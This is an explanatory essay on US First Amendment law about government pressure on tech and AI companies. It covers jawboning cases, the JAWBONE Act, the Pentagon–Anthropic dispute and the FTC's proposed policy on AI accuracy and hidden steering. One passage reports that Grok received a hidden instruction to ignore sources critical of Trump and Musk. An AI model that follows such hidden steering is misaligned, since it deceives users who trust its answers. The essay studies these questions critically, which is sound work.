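Officials who have no power to order a company to change its model's answers can still ask it to. Lawyers call informal government pressure on a private company to suppress or change speech "jawboning". Officials may lawfully try to persuade the company, but they violate the First Amendment if they coerce it by threatening to use government power or offering not to use it. American courts drew this distinction in cases about books, gun insurance and social media posts, so applying it to chatbots takes some extrapolation. It also requires assuming that a model's answers are protected speech, which the courts have not settled.

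### Threats, favours and advice

Rhode Island once had a commission that decided which publications were unfit for young people. It sent lists of them to a book distributor, with reminders that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions and that the police had the same lists. A police officer then visited to see what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped circulating the publications. The commission could not punish anyone itself, and it argued that it only gave booksellers advice. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), the Supreme Court ruled for the publishers because the distributor had reasonably understood the notices as threats, so its compliance was not voluntary.

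In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same rule to an official with far more power. Maria Vullo ran the New York department that regulates insurers. According to the NRA, a gun-rights organisation, she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 and raised technical violations unrelated to guns. She allegedly said the department would be less interested in pursuing them if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's allegedly agreed. Vullo later sent letters encouraging all the insurers and banks her department supervised to review their ties to the NRA.

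An appeals court had found the letters even-handed in tone and the meeting ordinary regulation. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, because the appeals court had considered each event separately. An insurer that knew about the offer to Lloyd's would read a polite letter differently. The justices said that an offer to ignore violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. They assumed that the NRA's account was true, as courts do at that stage, and left open whether Vullo could claim immunity from damages.

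Lower courts usually weigh four factors: the official's words and tone, the official's regulatory power over the company, whether the company saw the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences. None is decisive, and Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to stress that they are only guideposts, according to SCOTUSblog. The central question is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat meant to punish or suppress speech.

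Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Jawboning stories*, describes a fairly clear case of unlawful pressure. Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to credit card companies on official letterhead and told them to stop doing business with the advertising website Backpage. A member of his staff had suggested reminding the companies that they could be prosecuted for money laundering. Dart claimed he was expressing a personal opinion, but a federal appeals court didn't believe him.

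Suppose a federal health official wants ChatGPT to say it is unsettled whether vaccines cause autism. The agency may change its own website, as the CDC did in November 2025, and OpenAI may choose to follow it. The official may also send OpenAI studies and argue about them. But if the official adds that the agency is reviewing a contract with OpenAI and would like to resolve both matters together, the message starts to resemble Vullo's offer to Lloyd's.

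The accuracy of the answer makes little difference to this test, because the First Amendment protects most false statements, with exceptions such as defamation and fraud. An official who threatened a company until its model denied the vaccine claim would also be coercing it, even though the denial is correct.

### What officials asked of social media companies

Two states and five social media users sued dozens of federal officials in 2022, alleging that they had pressured platforms into suppressing posts about COVID-19 and elections. The case reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). A federal district judge in Louisiana had found that officials at all the offices in the table had probably either coerced the platforms or encouraged them so strongly that the platforms' decisions counted as the government's. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for the region, drew finer distinctions.

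| Office | What its officials did | Fifth Circuit's view |
|---|---|---|
| White House | Pressed platforms, especially Facebook, to suppress vaccine misinformation, and publicly raised changes to antitrust law and Section 230 | Probably coerced and significantly encouraged |
| Surgeon General | Urged platforms to redesign their recommendation algorithms and penalise repeat offenders | Probably coerced and significantly encouraged, together with the White House |
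| FBI | Reported false information about voting and foreign influence campaigns | Probably coerced and significantly encouraged |
| CDC | Met platforms, sent examples of misinformation and answered their requests for fact-checks | Significantly encouraged, but did not coerce |
| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation, usually promising not to act on the platform's response | Significantly encouraged, but did not coerce |

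The courts also disagreed about the remedy. The district judge had barred officials from even urging platforms to remove protected speech. The Fifth Circuit narrowed the order to cover only coercion and significant encouragement, and defined the latter as active, meaningful control over a private party's decision.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court voted six to three to throw out the order, without deciding whether anyone had broken the law. It held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue in federal court, which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a court order would probably remedy. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, wanted evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a particular plaintiff's posts on it. Because the plaintiffs wanted an order covering future conduct, they also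 had to show a substantial risk that this would happen again.

The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts, and sometimes told the White House that a post broke no rule. Barrett noted that Facebook expanded its COVID-19 rules in early February 2021, before the White House officials in the case began contacting it. The expansion included the ban on claims that the virus was man-made, so those officials' messages can't be why Facebook adopted that ban.

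Barrett also mentioned that Facebook had worked with the CDC to update its list of false claims to remove, but saw no sign that the CDC had demanded the changes. An AI company could similarly work with an agency to compile a list of claims for its model to treat as false. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach, the list might count as the government's even without a threat if the agency controlled what went on it. The Supreme Court did not say whether that approach is right.

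There is a good case for letting officials talk to companies. A developer deciding how its model should answer questions about a new disease needs to hear from people who track it, and the platforms often asked the CDC for help. But a company may not feel free to ignore advice from an official with power over it. The White House messages are the hardest to defend as mere advice. One official, frustrated with Facebook over vaccine misinformation, wrote that the White House was "considering our options on what to do about it". Masnick thinks a few of these contacts came close to coercion but none amounted to it. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, thought the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

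### How the case ended

No court will now settle that disagreement in *Murthy*. After the case returned to Louisiana and Donald Trump became president again, his administration agreed to a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. Judge Terry Doughty accepted the ten-year decree in March 2026, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026).

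The decree covers the Surgeon General, the CDC and CISA, and protects only the plaintiffs' own posts on five platforms. These officials may not threaten the platforms with punishment to get the posts suppressed, but they may still tell a platform that something is false or harmful. The decree contains no finding or admission that the Biden administration censored anyone, as DiResta (2026) emphasises in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*. She argues that by the time it settled, the government wanted to lose, because a settlement supported its account of the previous administration. The Justice Department (2026) called its settlement of a related suit, *Berenson v. Biden*, a milestone "in the battle for free speech".

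The decree doesn't cover AI companies, but it may still affect their models' answers. DiResta worries that later readers, including AI systems, will take its official-looking text as proof of the allegations. A model trained on press releases about the settlement could treat a contested claim about the Biden administration as established, even if no official contacted its developer.

People can win these cases when they can more easily trace the suppression to government pressure. In *Rosado v. Bondi*, the people behind a Facebook group and a phone app that monitored immigration agents in the Chicago area accused federal officials of coercing Facebook and Apple into suppressing both. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Judge Jorge Alonso granted them a preliminary injunction on April 17, 2026, and the Miami Herald reports that the formal order followed in May. Alonso relied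 on several statements by Attorney General Pam Bondi and Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem. He wrote that the statements, though perhaps not direct threats to prosecute, were "intimations of a threat". Each plaintiff could point to a particular group or app that officials wanted removed, which most of the plaintiffs in *Murthy* could not do.

### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make such cases easier to bring. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Wyden Introduce Legislation to Guard First Amendment Speech Rights* explains that private contacts are hard to uncover and that courts dismiss cases when officials leave office. The bill covers chatbot providers as well as broadcasters and social media companies, according to AEI's *The JAWBONE Act*.

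The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), as introduced, would make it unlawful for a federal agency or employee to coerce, or try to coerce, one of these companies in order to change lawful expression. Anyone harmed could sue for damages. If the government asked a court to dismiss the case early, the judge could first allow 30 days to gather evidence, and 30 more for good cause. Agencies would also have to report their contacts with companies about speech, and a public website would summarise them.

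The bill lists eight signs of coercion, including whether the official spoke privately, whether the official said the message had no legal force, and whether the company acted against its own policies. The last sign could be useful in disputes over AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic publish their main rules. If a model's answers began to depart from its company's published rule on contested questions shortly after an official called the company, that would be evidence of coercion.

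On September 16, 2026, the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill 18 to 10. Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reports that three Democrats joined the Republicans. The bill still had to pass the full Senate and the House. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the bill's exemption for enforcing federal law would cover little involving AI, because few federal laws govern it. She said an Energy Department employee could be sued for asking a company to stop its model explaining how to enrich uranium. Cruz disagreed but promised to work on how the bill applies to AI. Cantwell's example seems overstated, because the bill forbids coercion and a plain request isn't coercion. But the bill's definition of coercion includes implying that something unfavourable might happen, so a cautious employee might not call at all.

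### Pressure on AI companies

In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta to complain that their chatbots had put Trump last when asked to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* reports that Bailey threatened the companies with a claim for deceptive business practices and demanded a huge range of documents about how they suppress or select material. He treated the ranking as a factual error, citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem, among other things. Trump did make that decision, but how much it should count in a ranking of presidents is a value judgement.

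Senator Marsha Blackburn made a blunter demand in late 2025, after Google's open model Gemma invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When a Google executive told a Senate hearing that models sometimes make things up, Blackburn replied that Google needed to "shut it down". Mchangama notes in *How to fight back against government censorship of chatbots* that Google disabled consumer access to Gemma the next day.

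The table applies the four factors to these two episodes, with the allegations against Vullo for comparison.

| Factor | Vullo and Lloyd's | Missouri attorney general | Senator Blackburn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and tone | A private offer | Formal accusations of deception | A blunt demand in public |
| Power over the company | Could investigate, fine and refer for prosecution | Could investigate and sue under state consumer law | Could question executives and propose laws, but not fine or prosecute |
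| Company's reaction | Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA | No announced change to the chatbots | Google withdrew consumer access the next day |
| Consequences mentioned | Enforcement for unrelated violations | A possible legal claim | None in the remark itself |

Bailey's letters are the closer match, even though they apparently achieved less. The Supreme Court said in *Vullo* that officials may not even attempt to coerce companies into suppressing views the government dislikes, so the letters could be unlawful even if they failed. The law professor Genevieve Lakier told Platformer that an attorney general can't threaten a consumer protection case to change how a company's products rank the president. Bailey could reply that states may act against companies that advertise false answers as facts. That argument would be stronger if the letters had concerned a checkable error, and in *Vullo*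 even real violations of insurance law did not excuse using enforcement to punish speech.

Missouri had been a lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, where Bailey argued that federal officials' pressure on platforms was unconstitutional. The free-speech group FIRE says in *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* that no lawsuit followed the letters to the AI companies, but thinks the letters still put considerable pressure on OpenAI. The demand for documents may have been the more effective part. Evelyn Douek, another law professor, told Platformer that officials can use embarrassing internal emails to shame companies into changing their policies, and that companies often prefer to appease politicians even when the law is on their side.

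Blackburn had a stronger complaint than Bailey because false accusations about a person can be defamatory. Google had its own reasons to withdraw a model that invented such accusations, but shutting it down also removed all its lawful answers. The timing suggests that the hearing influenced Google, but it doesn't prove that Google felt threatened. One senator can't punish a company alone, but a company with business before Congress may not want to risk opposing one.

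House Republicans have made a similar accusation against the previous administration. In March 2025 Jim Jordan, chair of the House Judiciary Committee, demanded records from 16 technology companies to find out whether Biden officials had pushed them to "censor lawful speech" in their AI products. The demand did not establish that they had. If officials had asked a company to make its model reject lawful claims, the same four factors would apply. They also apply to Jordan's own demand, since a company that hands over years of emails to a committee chair has a reason to avoid antagonizing the committee.

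Courts can do little about either legislator. The Constitution protects members of Congress from lawsuits over their legislative work, which includes most hearings and subpoenas. The JAWBONE Act names federal agencies, officers and employees, not members of Congress, and would not cover a state attorney general such as Bailey. So the bill probably would not have applied to any of these three episodes. It would apply more clearly to a federal regulator that privately threatened an AI company, and perhaps to an agency that announced how it might punish inaccurate models, as the Federal Trade Commission did in July 2026.

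### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic tests whether the government can punish an AI company for a position it has taken, though the dispute is about limits on military use of Claude, not what Claude treats as true. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger government systems.

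Anthropic challenged two parallel Pentagon designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Retaliation means punishing a speaker for what it has already said, and the First Amendment forbids it just as it forbids coercion. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic requested a rehearing on October 13, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

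The appeals court's reasoning could matter for truth judgments too. Any company that retrains its models can influence them, including how they answer questions about vaccines or presidents. An official who disliked a model's answers could cite that ability as a security risk, and a court would have to decide whether security was the real reason. The ruling may not extend that far, because a government has more freedom when it chooses its own military suppliers than when it objects to what a chatbot tells the public.

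### Why pressure on training is harder to challenge

A change in a model's training leaves much less evidence than the deletion of a Facebook post. When Facebook deletes a post, the person who wrote it can see that it is gone, Facebook can look up when it acted, and a court can compare that date with officials' emails.

Suppose an official with influence over a pending merger tells an AI company's lobbyist that the company's model is too dismissive of the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. The company rewrites its instructions to raters and adds some synthetic articles to the training data. Three months later, a new version of the model says the virus probably came from a laboratory. No post has been removed, and users usually have no old answer to compare with the new one. A virologist whose studies the old version cited may never find out that the new version leaves them out.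 EFF points out that even with ordinary jawboning, the public and the victims can't always tell what has happened. In this case, it may also be impossible to say who the victims are.

If the virologist does notice and sues, *Murthy* would require evidence that the official's pressure caused the change. But a new version of a model differs from the last in many ways, and the company could have had other reasons for changing the answer, such as complaints from users or a new intelligence assessment. Its internal documents might contain only an instruction to treat both theories fairly. The answer could also vary with the wording of the question, so the company might dispute that the answer had changed.

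Users would face a different obstacle, because a general interest in hearing others' speech doesn't give them standing to sue. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* claimed a "right to listen" to people whose posts the platforms had suppressed. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" because it would let any social media user sue over the censorship of someone else. The Court requires listeners to have a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. A ChatGPT user might have one, since the model answers that user directly, but would still have to identify a particular answer that government pressure had altered and show some harm from it. This is awkward because Eugene Volokh and others consider users' right to receive information the strongest reason for protecting chatbots' answers.

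Winning might not change the model either. A court can order an official to stop making threats, but the company may keep the changes it has already made. The plaintiffs in *Murthy* complained that platforms were still enforcing rules they had first adopted under pressure. Barrett answered that platforms were free to do so, even with rules "tainted by initial governmental coercion". Retraining a model costs more than dropping a rule, and if the company uses the altered model to write training data for the next one, the change could remain after the official has left office and the lawsuit has ended. A plaintiff could instead seek damages for a past injury, which doesn't require showing that it will happen again. But it is hard to say how much a slanted answer about the origin of a virus has harmed any particular user.

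Officials can also influence training without contacting the developer. If an agency funds or promotes a firm that rates news sites, and developers use the ratings to filter their training text, the agency may affect many models' answers. The Daily Wire and the Federalist, two conservative news outlets, brought a related claim against the State Department, which had supported firms that rated them unreliable. DiResta notes that no court decided whether such support made the government responsible for the ratings. The case ended in April 2026 with a decree that applies only to the State Department and bars it until January 2036 from funding or promoting tools meant to suppress or "fact-check" domestic media.

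The company is in the best position to sue, since it knows who called and what it changed. But it also has the most to lose by suing an official who can delay its merger. The distributor in *Bantam Books* and the insurers in *Vullo* didn't sue. The publishers and the NRA did, because they could see that they had lost a distributor or an insurer. When pressure changes a model's training, there may be nobody outside the company who can see such a loss.

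The JAWBONE Act would only partly fill this gap. As introduced, it forbids coercing a social media company into changing a content policy. For AI systems, it forbids coercion aimed at adding, altering or removing information that the system generates, but it doesn't mention policies. A judge could decide that pressure to change a model's training rules counts as pressure to change what it generates, or could infer from the different wording that Congress left training rules out. The bill also protects only expression that the First Amendment covers, so AI companies would lose most of its protection if courts held that a model's output isn't speech. Its reporting requirement is broader and includes contacts about a company's standards, processes and policies. A federal official's request to retrain a model could therefore appear on the public website even if nobody had standing to sue over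 it.

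## May a government require models to be truthful or neutral?

Officials who want to change what models treat as true can write a public standard of truth or neutrality and attach legal consequences to it, rather than rely on private calls and letters. Since July 2025 the Trump administration has tried this in two ways. It has set conditions for the models that federal agencies buy, which is probably mostly lawful. It has also proposed treating some kinds of steering as consumer deception, which would affect the chatbots everyone else uses and is much harder to reconcile with the First Amendment.

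### The models that federal agencies buy

*Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), or Executive Order 14319, requires US federal agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means a model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means it doesn't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them.

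The first principle resembles rules that OpenAI and Anthropic already publish. The order's definition of DEI, however, is not neutral. It includes "critical race theory, transgenderism, unconscious bias, intersectionality, and systemic racism". One of the order's examples, an image generator that changed the race or sex of the Pope and the American founders, is a fair complaint about accuracy. But researchers still disagree about whether systemic racism explains part of the racial gap in average test scores. An answer that presents it as one of several possible explanations, and states the uncertainty, follows the first principle. An official could still say the answer violates the second, because the order identifies the concept as objectionable.

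Russell Vought, the White House budget director, issued the detailed instructions on December 11, 2025, in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-26-04. It repeated the two principles without the words "such as DEI". Agencies had to write the principles into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, into existing ones. By March 11, 2026, they also had to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that violate the principles. The memo exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

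Every vendor has to supply four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses;
- a summary of the model's training, risks and test scores;
- guides for users;
- a channel for complaints about answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can ask for more if it plans a sensitive use, such as a chatbot for the public. It can request the system prompt, especially the instructions for how the model should respond when reliable information conflicts or is open to interpretation. It can also request the results of political bias tests and a list of any changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules.

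An agency could learn more about a model's truth judgments from these documents than ordinary users can. But the memo sets no passing score and names no approved sources, so each agency has to decide for itself whether an answer is untruthful. Suppose the CDC buys a model that flatly denies that vaccines cause autism. The denial follows the scientific evidence, but the CDC now treats the question as open on its website, so an employee could report the model for failing to acknowledge uncertainty.

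A vendor that refuses to fix a violation can lose the contract and, under the order, must then pay for removing its model. Vought also told agencies to label the requirements as material to payment. The label matters because the government can sue contractors who knowingly make false statements material to payment.

There is little public record of how individual agencies have applied the memo. The clearest follow-through is a June 17, 2026 proposal to change federal purchasing rules by putting both principles into a standard contract clause. Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) quote the key passage in *Comments of TechFreedom*. The passage leaves out DEI, but also the exception for judgments that users can readily find out about. The original order let vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing their system prompts or specifications, but under the passage as quoted, a vendor that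 openly declared an ideological judgment might still be in breach.

### Buying a model and regulating one

A government has to choose among products when it spends public money, and it may choose the ones that suit its purposes. A health department doesn't censor anyone by picking one vaccine leaflet over another, or one chatbot over another. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF oppose the administration's wider policy, but even they concede that the order "may well be permissible" for models the government itself buys.

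The government's freedom to choose has limits. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a case brought by a rubbish hauler who had criticised a Kansas county board, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from losing government work in retaliation for their speech. Anthropic's court victory in California rested on the same ban on retaliation. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its money paid for, but it couldn't use the money to control the views the groups expressed outside the programme. By the same reasoning, an agency can demand a neutral assistant for its own staff, but it probably can't demand that the vendor's public chatbot give the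 same answers.

A rule about which models the government buys could also change what the public hears about race or vaccines. A vendor can satisfy an agency with a special system prompt, which leaves the public version unchanged. But the order concerns how developers build a model. A company that retrains its model to qualify may well sell the same model to everyone, because maintaining two is expensive. Unlike with regulation, the company could refuse the contract, though refusing would be costly for some.

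The order reflects this distinction by stating that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". M-26-04 also does not govern how agencies regulate other people's use of AI.

On the day Vought issued the memo, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which deals with the private market. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* lists the order's main measures against state AI laws. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court, asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state standards, and told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200*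 (2026), which eight other groups signed, objects that the order left the FTC no discretion to conclude that federal law does not override such state laws.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC (2026) published its proposed statement on July 1, after a 2–0 vote, and took comments until July 31. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. The FTC does not seem to have issued a final version by early December.

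Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's longstanding test, a company deceives consumers if its claims, omissions or practices are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that affects their choices. Advertising a chatbot as a substitute for a lawyer, without evidence that it can do the job, is deceptive under this test, and the FTC has already brought a case over such advertising.

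The proposal extends the test to a model's aims. According to the FTC, AI companies have told consumers, directly or by implication, that their systems try to produce "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints". It cites marketing such as xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". Such claims lead consumers to expect answers that serve their own purposes, so under the proposal a company misleads them if it secretly trains its model to serve another purpose, whatever its motive. The FTC gives the example of a developer that distorts factual answers to correct what it regards as "historical injustices".

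The FTC's proposed policy statement exempts honest errors. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) explains that the FTC distinguishes intentional steering from hallucinations, which result from the limits of the technology. The proposal also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

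This leaves many of the hardest cases unresolved. For example, a company could have trained its model in early 2021 to reject the claim that COVID-19 was man-made, because the experts it consulted called the claim debunked. The model's answers would have come from a design decision, not a technical limit, but the company would still have been trying to be accurate. To distinguish it from a company pursuing an undisclosed agenda, the FTC would have to investigate why it made the decision, even though the proposal treats motive as irrelevant.

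A company can avoid liability by disclosing its aims, but a line in the terms of service isn't enough. The disclosure must be clear and prominent, and more so the further the model departs from what people expect. It must "dispel the notion that the system is designed to give the best answer possible".

### The case for the proposal

Hidden steering is a real consumer problem because users rarely notice false claims, as the persuasion experiments found, and know even less about what a company rewarded during training. The company knows what it rewarded, and it profits from users' trust. *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from the Washington national security think tank FDD, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical questions.

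Bilal Sayyed, who directed the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to January 2021, agrees in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026) that Section 5 covers AI, that a good motive doesn't excuse a misleading claim, and that fine print can't correct a false impression. He also wants to keep the exemption for hallucinations. But he would limit the FTC's theory to things the agency can verify, such as whether a model consulted the sources its maker named or followed a limit its maker announced.

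Grok is the best example of the harm the FTC describes. Someone who chose Grok because xAI called it truth-seeking could fairly feel cheated by the hidden instruction to ignore certain sources critical of Donald Trump or Elon Musk. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the FTC took no action against xAI over any of the Grok incidents, and that the Defense Department awarded the company a $200 million contract shortly after the "MechaHitler" posts. The hidden instruction makes the FTC's theory more plausible, but the agency's inaction is a reason to doubt that it would enforce the theory evenly.

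### What do consumers expect?

The FTC offers little evidence for its account of consumers' expectations. It asserts that people accept AI answers without further checking more than 90% of the time. Szóka and colleagues trace this figure to a *Forbes* article about an Anthropic report, which found that 8.7% of users checked facts and claims that mattered in their conversations with Claude. The others may have been busy or not cared much about the answer. Some may have checked elsewhere, which a study of conversations would probably miss.

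Sayyed argues that even if the figure is right, it shows only that people rely on the answers, not what they believe about the model's training. They may expect a company to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone. The FTC concedes that most systems pursue several objectives and that consumers often expect this, so it needs some way to tell which undisclosed objectives would surprise them. It admits that the line "may be difficult to draw".

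The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, by contrast, cites surveys by YouGov, Gallup and others that found widespread distrust of AI. These surveys make it harder to assume that everyone trusts chatbots to be neutral, but they don't refute the FTC, because a person can distrust AI in general and still rely on a particular answer.

The FTC also has not shown that companies do what it fears. According to Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *CTRL + ALT + DECEIVE?* (2026), all but one of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and the exception is an ordinary case about misleading claims for a conversational AI tool. Sayyed notes that the FTC's main evidence of deliberate distortion is one news report about an Anthropic employee's remarks. The FTC requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for their claims, and he thinks it should hold its own policy to a comparable standard.

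This objection is the easiest to answer, because the FTC can order companies to hand over information about their marketing and training, and it can commission surveys. If most users turned out to believe that ChatGPT has no built-in positions on disputed questions, the case for requiring some disclosure would be much stronger.

### The government as arbiter of truth

The constitutional objection would remain even with better surveys. Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member who had never served in the military, claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor. A federal law made it a crime to lie about military decorations, and the Supreme Court struck that law down by six votes to three in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012).

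Four of the six justices reasoned that a statement doesn't lose First Amendment protection just because it is false. If an interest in truth were enough to justify punishment, the government would have "a broad censorial power unprecedented in this Court's cases". Laws against fraud, perjury and defamation are different because they require something more than falsity, such as a victim or a dishonest gain. The other two agreed with the result on narrower grounds, and thought laws against false statements about subjects such as history and social science would be especially dangerous.

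Anyone could have checked whether Alvarez had a medal. If the government can't punish a lie that easy to disprove merely because it is false, it can hardly punish a company because its model gives the wrong answer about the origin of a virus.

The FTC can reply that it is enforcing a promise, as it does against any seller whose product doesn't match the advertisement. Szóka and colleagues, who write for a free-market technology group, answer that the FTC can't police a promise of accuracy without deciding what is accurate. In 2004, they note, an advocacy group asked the FTC to investigate Fox News for calling itself "Fair and Balanced". Timothy Muris, the Republican chairman at the time, declined because there was no way to assess the slogan without assessing the news. Encyclopedia publishers have made bolder promises. *Encyclopaedia Britannica* advertised itself in 1910 as the "sum of human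 knowledge", but the FTC has pursued such publishers over their sales methods, not their objectivity.

Szóka and colleagues also describe a case that shows how a promise about a publication can be enforceable. The FTC sued the publisher of a book about reversing type 2 diabetes. In 2020 a federal court declined to judge whether the book's medical advice was sound, but it found that the FTC could act on two claims in the advertising. One was that the method had nothing to do with changing one's diet, although part of it dealt only with diet. The other was that scientists had proved the method worked in 28 days, although nobody had tested it.

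The same division works well for chatbots. If a company advertises that its medical answers come only from peer-reviewed studies, but its model also uses the company's own press releases, the FTC can prove the claim false without taking a view on vaccines. The FTC has nothing comparable to check when a company calls its model "truth-seeking". Courts call such language puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable buyer to treat as a factual claim.

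Szóka and colleagues think the market can handle the rest, because users can put one question to several chatbots and compare the answers. Comparing helps less than they suggest, because models share many factual mistakes and a user can't easily tell which of two confident answers is slanted. These problems are a reason to make companies disclose more facts about their models, but they don't qualify the FTC to decide which answer is right.

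Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point to two official positions on disputed facts that show the danger: the CDC's changed position on vaccines and a White House memorandum that treats the 2020 election as stolen. Under the FTC's theory, commissioners who followed the CDC could say that a model suppresses accuracy if it flatly denies the vaccine claim. The three groups expect that almost nobody would call it consumer protection if an agency told newspapers to give up an undisclosed ideology or print a prominent disclaimer.

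Governments require accuracy in narrower settings. The ACLU's *AI Policy Statement; Matter No. P264200* (2026) cites the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which the FTC has enforced against companies whose automated reports wrongly linked prospective tenants to criminal records. Such a report concerns one person, is used in a decision about that person's housing, and can be checked against court files. Few answers to general questions about politics or science have all three features.

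### Whose ideology counts as a distortion?

The FTC's examples of distortion include "equity", "historical injustices" and left-wing ideology, with no matching example from the right. Sayyed argues that an undisclosed safety rule steers users away from their goals just as much as undisclosed ideas about equity do. Consumers may expect only the safety rule, but the FTC would need evidence of that. Without it, the one-sided examples suggest that the agency is using deception law to supervise viewpoints. Viewpoint discrimination, or treating speech differently because of the opinion it expresses, is among the hardest things for a government to defend in an American court.

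Adding conservative examples would only partly help. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF contend that even an impartial demand for neutrality discriminates, because it forbids developers to build models with an outlook of their own. For example, a church that trained a chatbot on its doctrine about euthanasia would have to dilute it or label it to the FTC's satisfaction. The ACLU reaches a similar conclusion from *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court rejected ideological rebalancing. The ACLU treats OpenAI's published rules about evidence and extremism as editorial choices like those of a social media platform.

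The proposal could also influence companies without a lawsuit. An FTC investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, so a cautious developer might soften its model's answers about racism to avoid one. An official notice can suppress speech without being binding, as in *Bantam Books*. A vague policy suppresses more speech than a precise one because companies can't tell how much they must change to avoid an investigation.

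### What companies would have to disclose

Even a compulsory disclaimer is compelled speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make a lawyer who advertised "no legal fees" add that clients who lost might owe court costs, because the added information was "purely factual and uncontroversial". In 2018 the Court refused to extend that rule to a California law that made pregnancy centres opposed to abortion post a notice about where to get one.

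A statement that a model is "not designed to give the best answer" looks more like the second case. A developer who tells a model to mention discrimination when it discusses test scores probably thinks this makes the answer better. The disclaimer would force the developer to profess the government's opinion of that choice. Sayyed thinks the FTC could solve the problem by accepting any accurate description of a model's objectives in the company's own words. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF are also more comfortable with the disclosure of facts, such as an existing system prompt, than with making companies label their values.

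### The claim against Colorado

The FTC argues that companies that train chatbots to avoid discriminatory responses may violate Section 5 (Rozen and Godoy, 2026, *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*). It singles out Colorado's AI law, which it describes as requiring companies to "avoid output that might lead to disparate impacts", meaning worse results for some groups than for others (quoted in Steptoe, *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*). The FTC reasons that companies might make their answers less accurate to comply. In its view, a state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law overrides, or preempts, it. Commenters who agree on little else objected to this treatment of state law.

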